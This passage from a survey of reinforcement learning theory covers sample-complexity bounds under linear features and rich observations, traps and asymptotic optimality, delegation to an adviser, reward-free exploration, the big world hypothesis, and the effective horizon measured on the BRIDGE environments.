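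| Assumption about the d features | Samples | Polynomial computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | polynomial | yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | polynomial | known for few actions, or for transitions without randomness |
| Every policy's values linear | polynomial | known with a simulator, or for transitions without randomness |
| Q* and V* linear | polynomial | impossible unless NP = RP |
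| Q* linear, nothing random | polynomial | yes |

Two results from 2026 cover deterministic transitions, both with random starting states and noisy rewards. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an algorithm that works through the task one step at a time. For each step, it looks for d policies whose average features can be combined, with coefficients that aren't too large, to give the average features of any other policy. Data from those d policies then determine the values of all the rest. An algorithm from 2024 handles random transitions, but its running time is exponential in the number of actions, so the general case remains open.

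Ke and colleagues assume that every policy's values are linear. Earlier efficient algorithms needed a simulator to return to a state and remeasure its value each time the policy changed. With random starting states, an agent without a simulator may never see the same state twice. Their algorithm keeps only the part of each episode that begins at the last state-action pair it was still uncertain about. After that point the agent is in well-explored states, where the algorithm has frozen the policy, so the recorded return stays valid permanently. The regret is of order dH³√K, which does not depend on the number of states and matches the best possible rate in one-step tasks.

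*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) studies an assumption between the last two, that only the policies in a given subset have linear values, and finds that learning is computationally hard under this assumption too.

### A few hidden situations behind many observations

The coffee robot calculation assumed that the learner knew which situation each image shows. In the harder version, the learner has only a list of candidate functions, one of which is Q*. This is the "rich observations" setting, in which a few hidden states generate a huge number of possible observations, and each observation comes from only one hidden state.

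In 2016, Nan Jiang, Akshay Krishnamurthy and others proposed a measure for such problems, the *Bellman rank*. If a candidate function is correct, its value for a state and action equals, on average, the reward plus its own best value at the next state. A candidate's Bellman error under a policy is the average amount by which it misses this equality over the states the policy reaches. The Bellman rank is the rank of a table of these errors for one step of the task, with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate.

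For the robot, the rank is at most eight. At any given step the robot is in one of eight situations, and the policy affects only how likely each one is, so every row of the matrix is a combination of the same eight rows, one for each situation.

Like R-MAX, the learner is optimistic. It follows the policy of the candidate with the highest predicted return. If the policy achieves that return, it is near-optimal, because the true Q* is still on the list and its predicted return is no higher. If the return falls short, the candidate must have a Bellman error at some step on the states just visited, and the learner removes every candidate with a clear error there. Each shortfall adds a row to the table that differs substantially from the earlier rows, and the table's rank roughly limits how many times this can happen.

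The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the Bellman rank, the horizon and the number of actions, but only logarithmic in the number of candidates. A million candidates contribute a factor of about 14, and the number of possible images, 2⁹⁰⁰, has no effect. Linear MDPs also have a low Bellman rank. Du and colleagues note that the original algorithm wasn't computationally efficient. Later algorithms for rich observations first find a small set of policies that together reach every reachable hidden state about as often as possible, then use data from those policies to learn a good one.

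### A single measure of difficulty

By 2021 theorists had several conditions like Bellman rank, each sufficient for learning but none known to be necessary. Foster and colleagues looked for a quantity that would give lower bounds as well. Their *decision-estimation coefficient* starts from a class 𝓜 of possible environments that contains the true one, and a current guess M̄:

dec_λ(𝓜, M̄) = min_p max_{M∈𝓜} E_{π∼p} [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − λ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

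Here f^M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M, and π_M is the best policy there. D² is the squared Hellinger distance. It is zero if episodes under π look the same in M as in the guess, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart. The learner chooses a random mixture p of policies, and an opponent then chooses the environment. The coefficient is small if some mixture, in every environment of the class, either loses little reward or produces data that distinguishes the environment from the guess. The weight λ sets how much lost reward one unit of D² offsets.

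For a bandit with A arms, the coefficient is about A/λ. If a learner always plays the minimising mixture, its regret over K rounds is about K·A/λ plus λ times its total error in estimating the environment. Setting λ to √(AK) makes both terms about √(AK), which is the best possible rate up to logarithms.

If the guess is the blank version of Weisz and colleagues' environment, any mixture of policies is very unlikely to try at least one action. If that action is the special one, the learner loses about half of the return and learns almost nothing, so the coefficient stays large until λ is exponentially large. This gives a lower bound of order 2^d for linear Q*, which falls to d when nothing is random. For tabular environments, the coefficient gives √(HSAK), which matches the exact bound for a total reward of at most 1.

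The lower and upper bounds don't fully match. For linear MDPs, the coefficient gives a lower bound of only √(dK), while the true rate is d√K. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) explains that the lower bound reflects only the difficulty of exploring, while the upper bound also reflects the difficulty of estimating the model. Work in 2024 closed this gap for bandits, but it is still large in reinforcement learning. There is therefore no exact account yet of which environments an agent can learn with few samples.

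Existing results show that the robot with a hundred yes/no facts can learn its 600 weights from a number of samples that does not depend on its 10³⁰ states if its transitions have low rank, if every policy's values are weighted sums of the facts, or if nothing in its world is random. If we know only that 600 weights would describe the optimal values, no algorithm is guaranteed to find them with a reasonable number of samples when there are many actions and some randomness. Better features, whether from an engineer or a pretrained network, make it more likely that the right weights exist, but the number of samples needed to find them also depends on the robot's transitions.

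## 2010 to 2026: environments without resets, fixed tasks or a known size

All the learners so far had at least one advantage that an agent outside a simulator may lack. Some could start again after a mistake, most knew how many states and actions there were, and nearly all had a single reward function to learn. Since 2010, theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time. In some cases a guarantee is still possible but requires more experience, and in others no algorithm can have one.

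### Mistakes with no way back

A *trap* is a state from which an agent can never recover the reward it has lost. The simplest environment with a trap has two doors, each leading to a room with no exit. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives none. The good room is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and the doors look the same in both worlds.

Suppose a learner opens the left door with probability q. Over T steps, it loses qT on average in the world where the good room is on the right, and (1−q)T in the other. These losses add up to T for every q, so every algorithm loses at least T/2 on average in one of the two worlds. Over a million steps, that is at least 500,000, while the √(DSAT) formula gives about 13,000 for the coffee robot.

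Resets remove the problem, because a learner that opens the wrong door in the first episode can open the other one in every later episode. An exit also limits the loss. If the agent needs D steps on average to leave a room and return to the doors, a wrong first choice loses it about D steps of reward, and the diameter of the environment is also about D. Without exits, the diameter is infinite. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) note in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that regret bounds without discounting always need some form of ergodicity assumption, which roughly means that no action can permanently cut the agent off from the rest of the environment.

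The PAC-MDP count avoids the difficulty because it compares the agent only with the best achievable from its current state. An agent that opens the wrong door makes one mistake, and then does as well as any agent could in a room that has no reward, so its count stays at 1. Guarantees such as R-MAX's therefore hold in environments with traps, but they don't keep the agent out of those traps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it entered an inescapable "hell" state by its own actions. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in such environments.

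### A list of possible environments

In the most general environments, what happens next can depend on everything that has happened so far. Each situation then includes the whole history, so none occurs twice, and a learner cannot count how often an action in a given situation led to each outcome. Theorists therefore replaced the table of states with a list of possible environments that includes the true one.

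Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, gave such a list to an optimistic agent. The agent finds the environment on the list that allows the highest return and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent strikes it off and chooses again. If nothing on the list is random, each contradiction removes at least one environment, so there can only be finitely many. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the return it expects, and by the same argument as for R-MAX that return is at least the true optimum. For N environments, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than ε is at most

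N · log(1/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 460 steps per environment.

Sunehag and Hutter remark that a Bayesian agent does not always become optimal, even with a finite list of environments and a positive prior probability for each. A Bayesian agent chooses the action with the highest expected return, weighting each environment by how probable the agent thinks it is. Suppose the agent has a safe button that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a red button that permanently fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 per step. If its prior probability for the good outcome is 40%, the red button's expected reward is 0.4 per step, less than the safe button's 0.5. So the agent never presses the red button and never sees anything that could change this estimate.

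| | Red button leads to 1 forever | Red button leads to 0 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent, 40% prior | earns 0.5 forever, never optimal | earns 0.5 forever, optimal |
| Optimistic agent | earns 1 forever, optimal | earns 0 forever, counted as optimal after one mistake |

The optimist passes the formal test in both worlds, although in one of them it ruins its own future. The Bayesian agent fails the test in one world because it is cautious. With a prior of 60%, it would have pressed the button too. No experience can correct the prior in time, so whether the agent presses the button depends entirely on the one its designer chose.

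If the environments are random, a single observation rarely contradicts any of them. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag's algorithm, MERL, therefore tests predictions about total reward:

1. Among the environments still on the list, find the two whose predictions differ most about some policy's return over the next d steps. The candidates are the policies that are optimal for one of the remaining environments.
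2. If the predictions differ by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps and compare the actual return with both predictions. At least one of them is wrong on average.
3. Keep a running total of each environment's errors, and remove an environment when its total is too large to be chance.
4. If no two predictions differ by that much, follow the best policy for any environment still on the list. Since all of them roughly agree, that policy is close to optimal in the true one.

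With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, d is about 670 steps. Up to logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

N / (ε²(1−γ)³),

and Lattimore and colleagues have a lower bound that matches it apart from logarithms. The horizon and the error appear just as they do in the bound for ordinary discounted tasks, with N in place of S × A.

That replacement can make the bound far larger. There are 8³² ways to assign a next state to each of the coffee robot's 32 state-action pairs, or about 8 × 10²⁸ possible environments, even if nothing is random and the rewards are known. A bound proportional to N, the number of environments on the list, is useless here. A tabular learner needs only 32 tests, because each new transition it observes rules out seven-eighths of the remaining environments. As in the tabular case, the lower bound comes from lists without this regularity.

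### Every computable environment

A designer who can't write down a finite list of environments might take the largest class that seems reasonable, every environment that a computer program could simulate. This class is infinite, and no useful bound on the number of mistakes is possible. Lattimore and Hutter asked only whether some agent eventually behaves optimally in every environment in this class that has no randomness. They defined two standards. A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent's shortfall from optimal behaviour goes to zero. For a *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent, only the average shortfall over time has to go to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

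Provably, no agent meets the strong standard for any computable discount function. With γ = 0.99, value can be measured as a weighted average of future rewards, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

1. In the first environment, "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. An agent that meets the standard must end up with a value close to 0.5 at all times. A run of 29 downs would cut its value to about 0.37, so after some time T it can never again press "down" 29 times in a row.
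2. The second environment is identical until T. From then on, the first 28 downs in a row pay nothing, but the 29th and every further one in the same run pays 1.
3. The agent never makes such a run after T, so it sees exactly the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way. Its value in the second environment is at most 0.5, while holding "down" is worth 0.75.

There is one such second environment for each possible T, so the list is infinite. An agent that follows fixed rules and makes only a bounded number of mistakes in the first environment can test "down" only a limited number of times, so it may miss a reward that becomes available just after its last test. Lattimore and colleagues state that an infinite class allows a finite bound if it is compact, meaning roughly that finitely many environments come close to every member of it. The size of the smallest such set then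 replaces N. Without compactness there is in general no finite bound.

The weak standard can be met for some discount functions, including the usual γᵗ, but not by any computable policy. If a program computes the agent's next action, another program can act as the environment, run the first program, and give a reward of 1 only for the other action. The agent then never receives a reward, although it could have received 1 at every step.

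Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, which no computer can run, explores in long bursts at ever longer intervals. Even this strategy fails for an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon at time t is about t. To find out whether an action has good long-run results, the agent must then stay with it for about as long as it has already existed. It cannot do that repeatedly and still act well most of the time.

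The results above apply to agents whose actions are a fixed function of their history, and the result is different for agents that can act randomly. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that meets the strong standard with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

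A simpler agent shows how randomness gets around the proof. Suppose six downs in a row unlock the reward, and at step t the agent presses "down" with probability t^(−1/6), independently of its earlier presses. That probability is 10% at step one million and keeps falling, so the agent's expected loss goes to zero. The chance of six downs in a row is about 1/t. These chances sum to infinity over all t, so the agent will almost certainly keep making such runs, however late the reward becomes available. It never commits to a losing run in advance. If the required run grew longer with time, the chances could have a finite sum, which is why the bound on the horizon matters.

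### Trying everything

The same argument implies that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually press the red button, whatever the button does. If it never did, some computable environment would match everything the agent ever sees but give a reward of 1 for pressing the button. The agent would have to press it eventually to be optimal there, and because it cannot tell that environment from its own, it would press the button in its own as well.

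Cohen, Catt and Hutter concluded in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that, for an asymptotically optimal agent, every event either eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. An agent that can no longer reach a dangerous button has probably lost the ability to do much else.

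The theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's prospects never approach the highest possible reward. An agent already earning the maximum would have no reason to explore. The theorem applies only to agents that have the guarantee, and it doesn't predict when they will come to harm. An agent that stops exploring early may well survive, but in some environments it will miss a better policy forever.

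Asymptotic optimality is therefore the wrong standard for agents in dangerous environments, because it does not penalize falling into a trap and rules out the caution needed to avoid one.

### An adviser who avoids the traps

The two-door proof assumes that the learner has nothing to go on except its own experience. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, gave the agent an adviser. At each step the agent can act for itself or let the adviser choose the action, and it watches what the adviser does. The adviser has to meet two conditions:

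- It never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one whose cost does not fade away as the agent becomes more and more patient.
- In every state it takes some nearly optimal action with at least a fixed probability, say 10%.

The adviser can act badly most of the time, as long as its mistakes are reversible. An earlier version by Kosoy required the optimal action to be the adviser's most likely choice in every state.

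The agent has a list of N finite MDPs and knows how the adviser would behave in each one. Its environment never resets. Kosoy proved that some policy has a regret of order (1−γ)^(1/4) in every MDP on the list, with value measured between 0 and 1, so the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Without an adviser, the regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two-door worlds, however close γ is to 1. In terms of total reward over n steps, the regret with the adviser is of order n^(3/4). For 100 million steps that would be about a million, or 1% of the maximum, ignoring the constant.

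The agent works in short blocks of steps. At the start of each block, it samples one environment from the list according to the environments' current probabilities and plans to act well in it. Before each step, it checks whether the adviser might take the intended action in every environment the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never does anything catastrophic. Otherwise, the agent looks for another action that passes a similar test, and delegates if there is none.

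The agent delegates only when the adviser would act differently in some of the environments it has not yet ruled out. Each delegation therefore teaches the agent something about which environment it is in, so it cannot keep delegating for long. In the two-door world a single delegation is enough, because the adviser opens the door to the good room and the agent ends up there without having risked anything.

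The rate of (1−γ)^(1/4) comes from balancing two trade-offs. The agent drops an environment once its probability falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer delegations but a greater chance of dropping the true environment. Longer blocks allow better planning, but the agent revises its plan less often. Kosoy sets the threshold to (1−γ)^(1/4) and the block length to its inverse. If the horizon is 100 million steps, the threshold is 1% and a block is 100 steps. With ten environments and an adviser that takes a good action at least 10% of the time, the proof then allows for about 6,000 delegations on average, excluding runs in which the agent wrongly drops the true environment.

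Kosoy acknowledged that the model's main weakness is that the adviser must already know how to avoid every catastrophe. She called this unrealistic for humans and said it makes the model unsuitable for her intended use, an AI system that helps prevent catastrophes. She also proved a version of her result with "corrupt" states, in which the adviser and the reward signal are no longer reliable. This version assumes that the adviser never leads the agent into such a state.

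In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to cover only ergodic environments, because one of the proofs discards all states that the agent cannot reach from the start. But discarding those states doesn't make an environment ergodic. In the two-door world, the agent can reach either room from the start but can't get from one to the other. The proof doesn't discard such traps, because the agent can reach them.

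Kosoy believed that the result would extend to a much larger class than finite MDPs, though not to every environment. The discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about what an agent that learns human values can guarantee, includes one way to extend it, which is to assume a baseline policy that never strays too far from the best possible course, with distance measured by the time it would take to get back. One participant objected that in the real world getting back is usually impossible. The answer was that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. This is a proposal, not a theorem, and no bound can settle the disagreement because it is about what the world is like.

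### Any reward function

Engineers often change the reward function several times before an agent does what they want. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an agent must explore to be ready for all of these functions. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an opponent may have chosen, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. The same data must work for any number of reward functions.

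"Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" (2020) proved that an agent needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward function it might be given later, compared with SAH²/ε² for a single reward function known in advance. For the coffee robot's numbers with ε = 0.1, the formulas give 920,000 and 115,000 episodes. The ratio between them is the number of states, so it is 1.1 million for an environment with 1.1 million states.

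As in R-MAX's bound, the extra S arises because the learner needs to know in detail where each action leads. Suppose an action takes the learner from a single state to one of 1,000 rooms, each with a probability close to 1/1,000. Half the rooms are slightly more likely than that and half slightly less. If the learner knows which rooms give a reward, it only needs to estimate one number for each action, the chance of reaching one of those rooms. That takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. If any set of rooms might have rewards, the learner needs to know which rooms are more likely, and there are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Identifying one takes about 1,000 bits, and each try gives on the order of ε² bits, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000/ε² tries.

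Jin and colleagues put about S copies of this state at the end of a tree, all leading to the same set of destinations. An opponent can then choose a reward function that makes any one of the copies the best to reach, so the learner has to study every copy. That gives about S states, each with A actions and S possible destinations. The factor S² here is the number of states an action can start from multiplied by the number it can lead to.

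Their algorithm needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters only when ε is large, so it matches the lower bound except in its dependence on H. For each state and step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by following a random choice among all these policies, and estimates the transition probabilities from the data. Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could collect enough data on them. The algorithm can ignore a state if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²) at any given step. There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, and each visit can lose at most H in reward, so ignoring all of these states reduces the expected reward by at most ε/2.

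Learning each of k tasks separately would take on the order of k times SA episodes, leaving aside H and ε. In the worst case, reward-free exploration takes fewer episodes only if there are more than about S tasks. The lower bound assumes that the agent must be ready for every possible reward function. Jin and colleagues left open whether on the order of SA episodes would be enough if there were only a few reward functions, fixed in advance but hidden while the agent explores.

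### One policy in many environments

An agent that is ready for every reward function has, in effect, learned the whole table of transition probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much information an agent must carry about its environment if it is optimal for only one reward function. For an environment with n states and m actions, the amount is exactly n·log₂ m bits.

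The proof starts from complete ignorance, represented by a uniform distribution over all possible tables of transition probabilities. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. The proof then has three steps.

1. Ties are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities (more precisely, an analytic one), and it isn't zero everywhere. Such a function is zero only on a set of volume zero, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.
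2. Every policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Take two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal. In each state where the policies choose different actions, swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. The second policy now does exactly what the first one did before, so it is optimal in the new environment. Swapping doesn't change volumes, so the two shares are equal.
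3. Someone who learns which policy is optimal can therefore rule out all but 1/mⁿ of the environments, which is worth log(mⁿ) = n·log m bits.

Eight states and four actions allow 65,536 policies, so the optimal one carries 16 bits of information. The result is the same for any such reward function, and for discounted, finite and average-reward tasks. Sixteen bits is very little compared with the environment itself, whose full table of transition probabilities contains 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 independent numbers. Harwood and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which found that one can reconstruct an approximate transition table from the actions of an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals.

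The second step also implies that if two environments are drawn independently from this distribution, the optimal policy in one is optimal in the other with a probability of 1 in 65,536, the same as for a policy chosen at random. Training in a thousand such environments would not improve the odds, because they have nothing in common. An agent can generalise between environments only if they share some structure, for instance if "clockwise" moves the robot clockwise in all of them. The theorem does not apply in that case, because it requires a prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, and a prior that gives one action the same meaning everywhere would change.

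The theorem also implies a lower bound on learning. A learner that starts with no knowledge of the environment and ends with the optimal policy must have gained n·log m bits of information. Each observed transition reveals one of n next states, which provides at most log n bits. The learner therefore needs at least n·log m / log n transitions, which is six in the small example. With a hundred yes/no features and six actions, the minimum is about 3 × 10²⁸. Unlike the minimax bounds, which concern the hardest environment, this one concerns typical environments under the uniform prior.

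However, this result applies only to policies that are *exactly* optimal. In a typical environment drawn from the uniform prior, with a million states, ten actions and rewards between 0 and 1, every action scatters the agent almost evenly over all the states. The expected reward at the next step is therefore within about 0.003 of the average for all ten million state-action pairs, and no two policies can differ by more than about 0.006 in average reward per step. The optimal policy carries 3.3 million bits, but an agent that always takes the first action carries no information and does nearly as well.

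Harwood and colleagues note that their work is limited to exactly optimal policies without memory or randomness. They ask how much information a policy within δ of the optimum must carry. In large environments of this kind, such a policy need not carry any if δ is above 0.006. The theorem measures the information in an optimal policy, and doesn't establish that an agent needs a model of the world to do well.

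### Worlds bigger than the agent

An agent also needs enough memory to store its optimal policy, which takes n·log m bits for n states and m actions if the environment has no regularities that allow a shorter description. With ten actions, a trillion 16-bit numbers could store the policy for about 4.8 trillion states. Just 42 yes/no features produce about 4.4 trillion states.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this concern the *big world hypothesis*. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues describe it in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) as the hypothesis that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the optimal solution, however much experience it has. The agent should then keep adapting an approximate solution to its current situation rather than expect to settle on a final policy. This is a hypothesis about which problems matter, and no theorem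 supports it.

Most attempts to formalise the big world hypothesis put an artificial limit on the agent, for example on its memory or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent being part of the world. Their environment can simulate any computer program, and each part of it changes only in response to its neighbours. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that follow one simple rule. An agent is a program that runs in a finite region of this environment.

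They prove that an agent of this kind, under a condition on where its inputs come from, faces an ordinary problem with hidden states. They also prove that its capacity cannot exceed the size of its region, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce. For example, an agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on. It therefore cannot carry out a plan of 5,000 steps that never repeats, even if someone tells it the plan.

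The rest depends on a goal the paper introduces, called *interactivity*. It is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with the agent's past as input. It is high when the behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable. Interactivity cannot be computed in general, so the paper approximates it by the difference in prediction error between a predictor that stops learning now and one that continues to learn.

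Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that an agent pursuing this approximate goal is always limited by its capacity and falls short of the optimum if it stops learning. The second part is nearly true by definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the big world hypothesis's claim that an agent pursuing an ordinary reward has to keep learning. They call their central idea, that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, a "thesis" because it is speculative. They also speculate that an agent that can sustain high interactivity has the capacity to learn other goals.

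In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so it generates all the data it has to predict. A deep network with a standard nonlinearity failed to sustain interactivity, and its actions followed no predictable pattern. Deep linear networks produced a slowly changing wave, and their interactivity rose with width and especially with depth. The experiment tests learning algorithms on an artificial task and does not measure how much larger the real world is than an agent.

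Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2026) uses an economic model to give firmer results on what a learner should do when the world is too big for it. The learner tries to guess which of N possible states of the world is the true one from an endless series of noisy signals, but it has only M memory states. A learner with unlimited memory would find the answer with certainty. The limited learner does almost as well when N/M is small, and the gap widens as N/M grows.

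When N/M is large, it can be optimal for the learner never to guess some possibilities, whatever the signals, and to use its few memory states to tell the others apart. Leung finds that this can be the best strategy even if all the possibilities are equally likely and equally important, provided the signals are noisy enough or there are enough possibilities. Two learners who start with the same beliefs and see the same endless series of signals can also end up disagreeing permanently if one has more memory than the other. More experience would not remove the shortfall in this model, because the learner already sees infinitely many signals.

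## 2023 onward: why trained agents often do better than the worst case

Agents controlled by neural networks learn many video games from a few million steps of experience, and most of them explore almost at random. In the 20-state combination lock, random exploration needs about a million episodes. Optimistic algorithms such as R-MAX need only 20 episodes, but they keep a separate record for every state. The survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that such strategies do not carry over directly to large or continuous environments. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, instead explores by rules of thumb.

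The worst case may not be typical, but that alone does not explain which environments are easy, or why. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved that learning in a tree of histories takes exponentially long, looked for a measure of difficulty that would match how hard environments are in practice.

### 155 environments with every state listed

Calculating how hard an environment should be requires its full table of states, transitions and rewards. For many popular test environments, nobody knew even the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that lists every state and works out where each action leads and what reward it gives. They ran it on 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid.

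The resulting collection, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic environments. They have from tens to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some episodes to keep the number of states manageable.

They then trained two standard algorithms on each environment for five million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a network that outputs action probabilities, adjusting it in small steps to favour actions that turned out better than expected. DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning that uses a network instead of a table of estimates. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

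### The values of a random policy

With the full tables, Laidlaw and colleagues could also calculate how much each action is worth to an agent that chooses all its later actions at random. In the coffee task, a robot that first moves in either direction and then acts randomly delivers coffee in 2 cases out of 1,024. If it first tries to pick up or deliver something when there is nothing to pick up or deliver, it never succeeds. These values rank the actions correctly at every step, so a robot that always took the action with the highest value would deliver coffee every time.

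The same thing happens in a row of cells with one rewarded goal. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves, for five cells, that the value of acting randomly never rises with distance from the goal. An agent that moves towards higher values reaches the goal.

Ranking actions by their average reward under random later choices can also be wrong. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a runner who chooses between a forest path and a ridge. The forest path always leads to the finish, slowly, for a reward of 3/4. The ridge leads to a second fork, where one branch reaches the finish quickly for a reward of 1 and the other ends in a chasm. A runner who chooses at random at the second fork gets 1/2 on average from the ridge, so the forest looks better. But a runner who will choose correctly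 there should take the ridge.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of the BRIDGE environments, always taking the action with the highest random-policy value is optimal.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's values | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it. In the 15 environments without it that PPO solved, looking a few steps ahead before relying on the random policy's values was enough to find an optimal policy.

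### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this finding into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). In an environment without randomness, the agent needs only a fixed sequence of actions, which GORP finds one action at a time.

1. From the start, try each action and finish the episode with random actions. Do this m times for each action.
2. Average the total rewards and make the action with the highest average the permanent first step.
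3. Start again, take the permanent first step, and test every possible second action in the same way.
4. Continue to the end of the episode.

A more careful version tries every sequence of k actions, following each with random actions, and then keeps only the first action of the best sequence. With k = 2, it would find that the ridge can give a reward of 1 and would choose it.

For each of the H steps in the task, GORP needs A^k × m episodes of H steps, which makes a total of

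H² · A^k · m = H² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It takes the place of the full horizon in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

Suppose only one complete sequence earns a reward in the tree with two actions and 20 steps. Under the random policy, the correct first action has a value of one in 524,288, and the wrong one has a value of zero. Acting greedily on these values would be optimal, but GORP needs on the order of half a million episodes per action to detect the difference. This large m makes the effective horizon about 20, the same as the full horizon.

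Now suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it stays on the right path and nothing more after its first mistake. The right action always earns at least 1 more than the wrong one, so trying each action once is enough to tell them apart. GORP needs two episodes per step, or 40 in all, and the effective horizon is 1. The tree still has about a million states where the agent has to choose, but GORP never visits most of them.

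GORP compares total rewards, so it makes no difference if the agent receives the whole sum only at the end, as long as random play still earns different amounts after different actions.

In general, if rewards are never negative, the number of tries per action is at most about

Q · V* / Δ²,

apart from logarithms. Q is the action's value when the agent acts randomly after its k chosen steps, V* is the best achievable return, and Δ is the gap between the best action's value and the next best. GORP is therefore expensive when the gap is small compared with the rewards.

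No fixed number of lookahead steps works in every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues add a decoy to the sparse tree, a wrong first action that gives an immediate reward of 3/4. Random play after the right first action almost never gets any reward, so the decoy looks better until k, the number of lookahead steps, equals the full length of the task.

### Predicting PPO and DQN

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The game has three actions, so this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

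"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" compares the effective horizon with four earlier bounds. Two are the worst case and R-MAX's limit of S × A × H steps. The third is the *covering length*, the number of episodes in which a random agent has an even chance of trying every action in every state. The fourth is the *planning window*, the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider to choose correctly.

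| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO | Correct on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| R-MAX's limit | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |
| GORP's actual steps | 0.79 | 0.65 | 7.3 | 82% |
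| The other deep algorithm's actual steps | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The correlations measure how well a bound ranks the solved environments by the number of steps the algorithm needed. The effective horizon ranks them about as well as PPO's results rank DQN's, and vice versa. In the last column, always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, because PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so the worst-case bound is almost useless for this prediction. R-MAX's limit is close to the right size but hardly helps to rank the environments, so the number of states is a poor guide to which ones are hard for PPO.

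The evidence on changed rewards is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra rewards for progress and checked how well each bound predicted the change in learning time. The correlation for the effective horizon was 0.48 with PPO and 0.35 with DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the planning window. Three of the bounds don't depend on rewards, so they predict no change. Their typical error with PPO was a factor of 1.3, versus 2.4 for the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues still describe the effective horizon's predictions as accurate.

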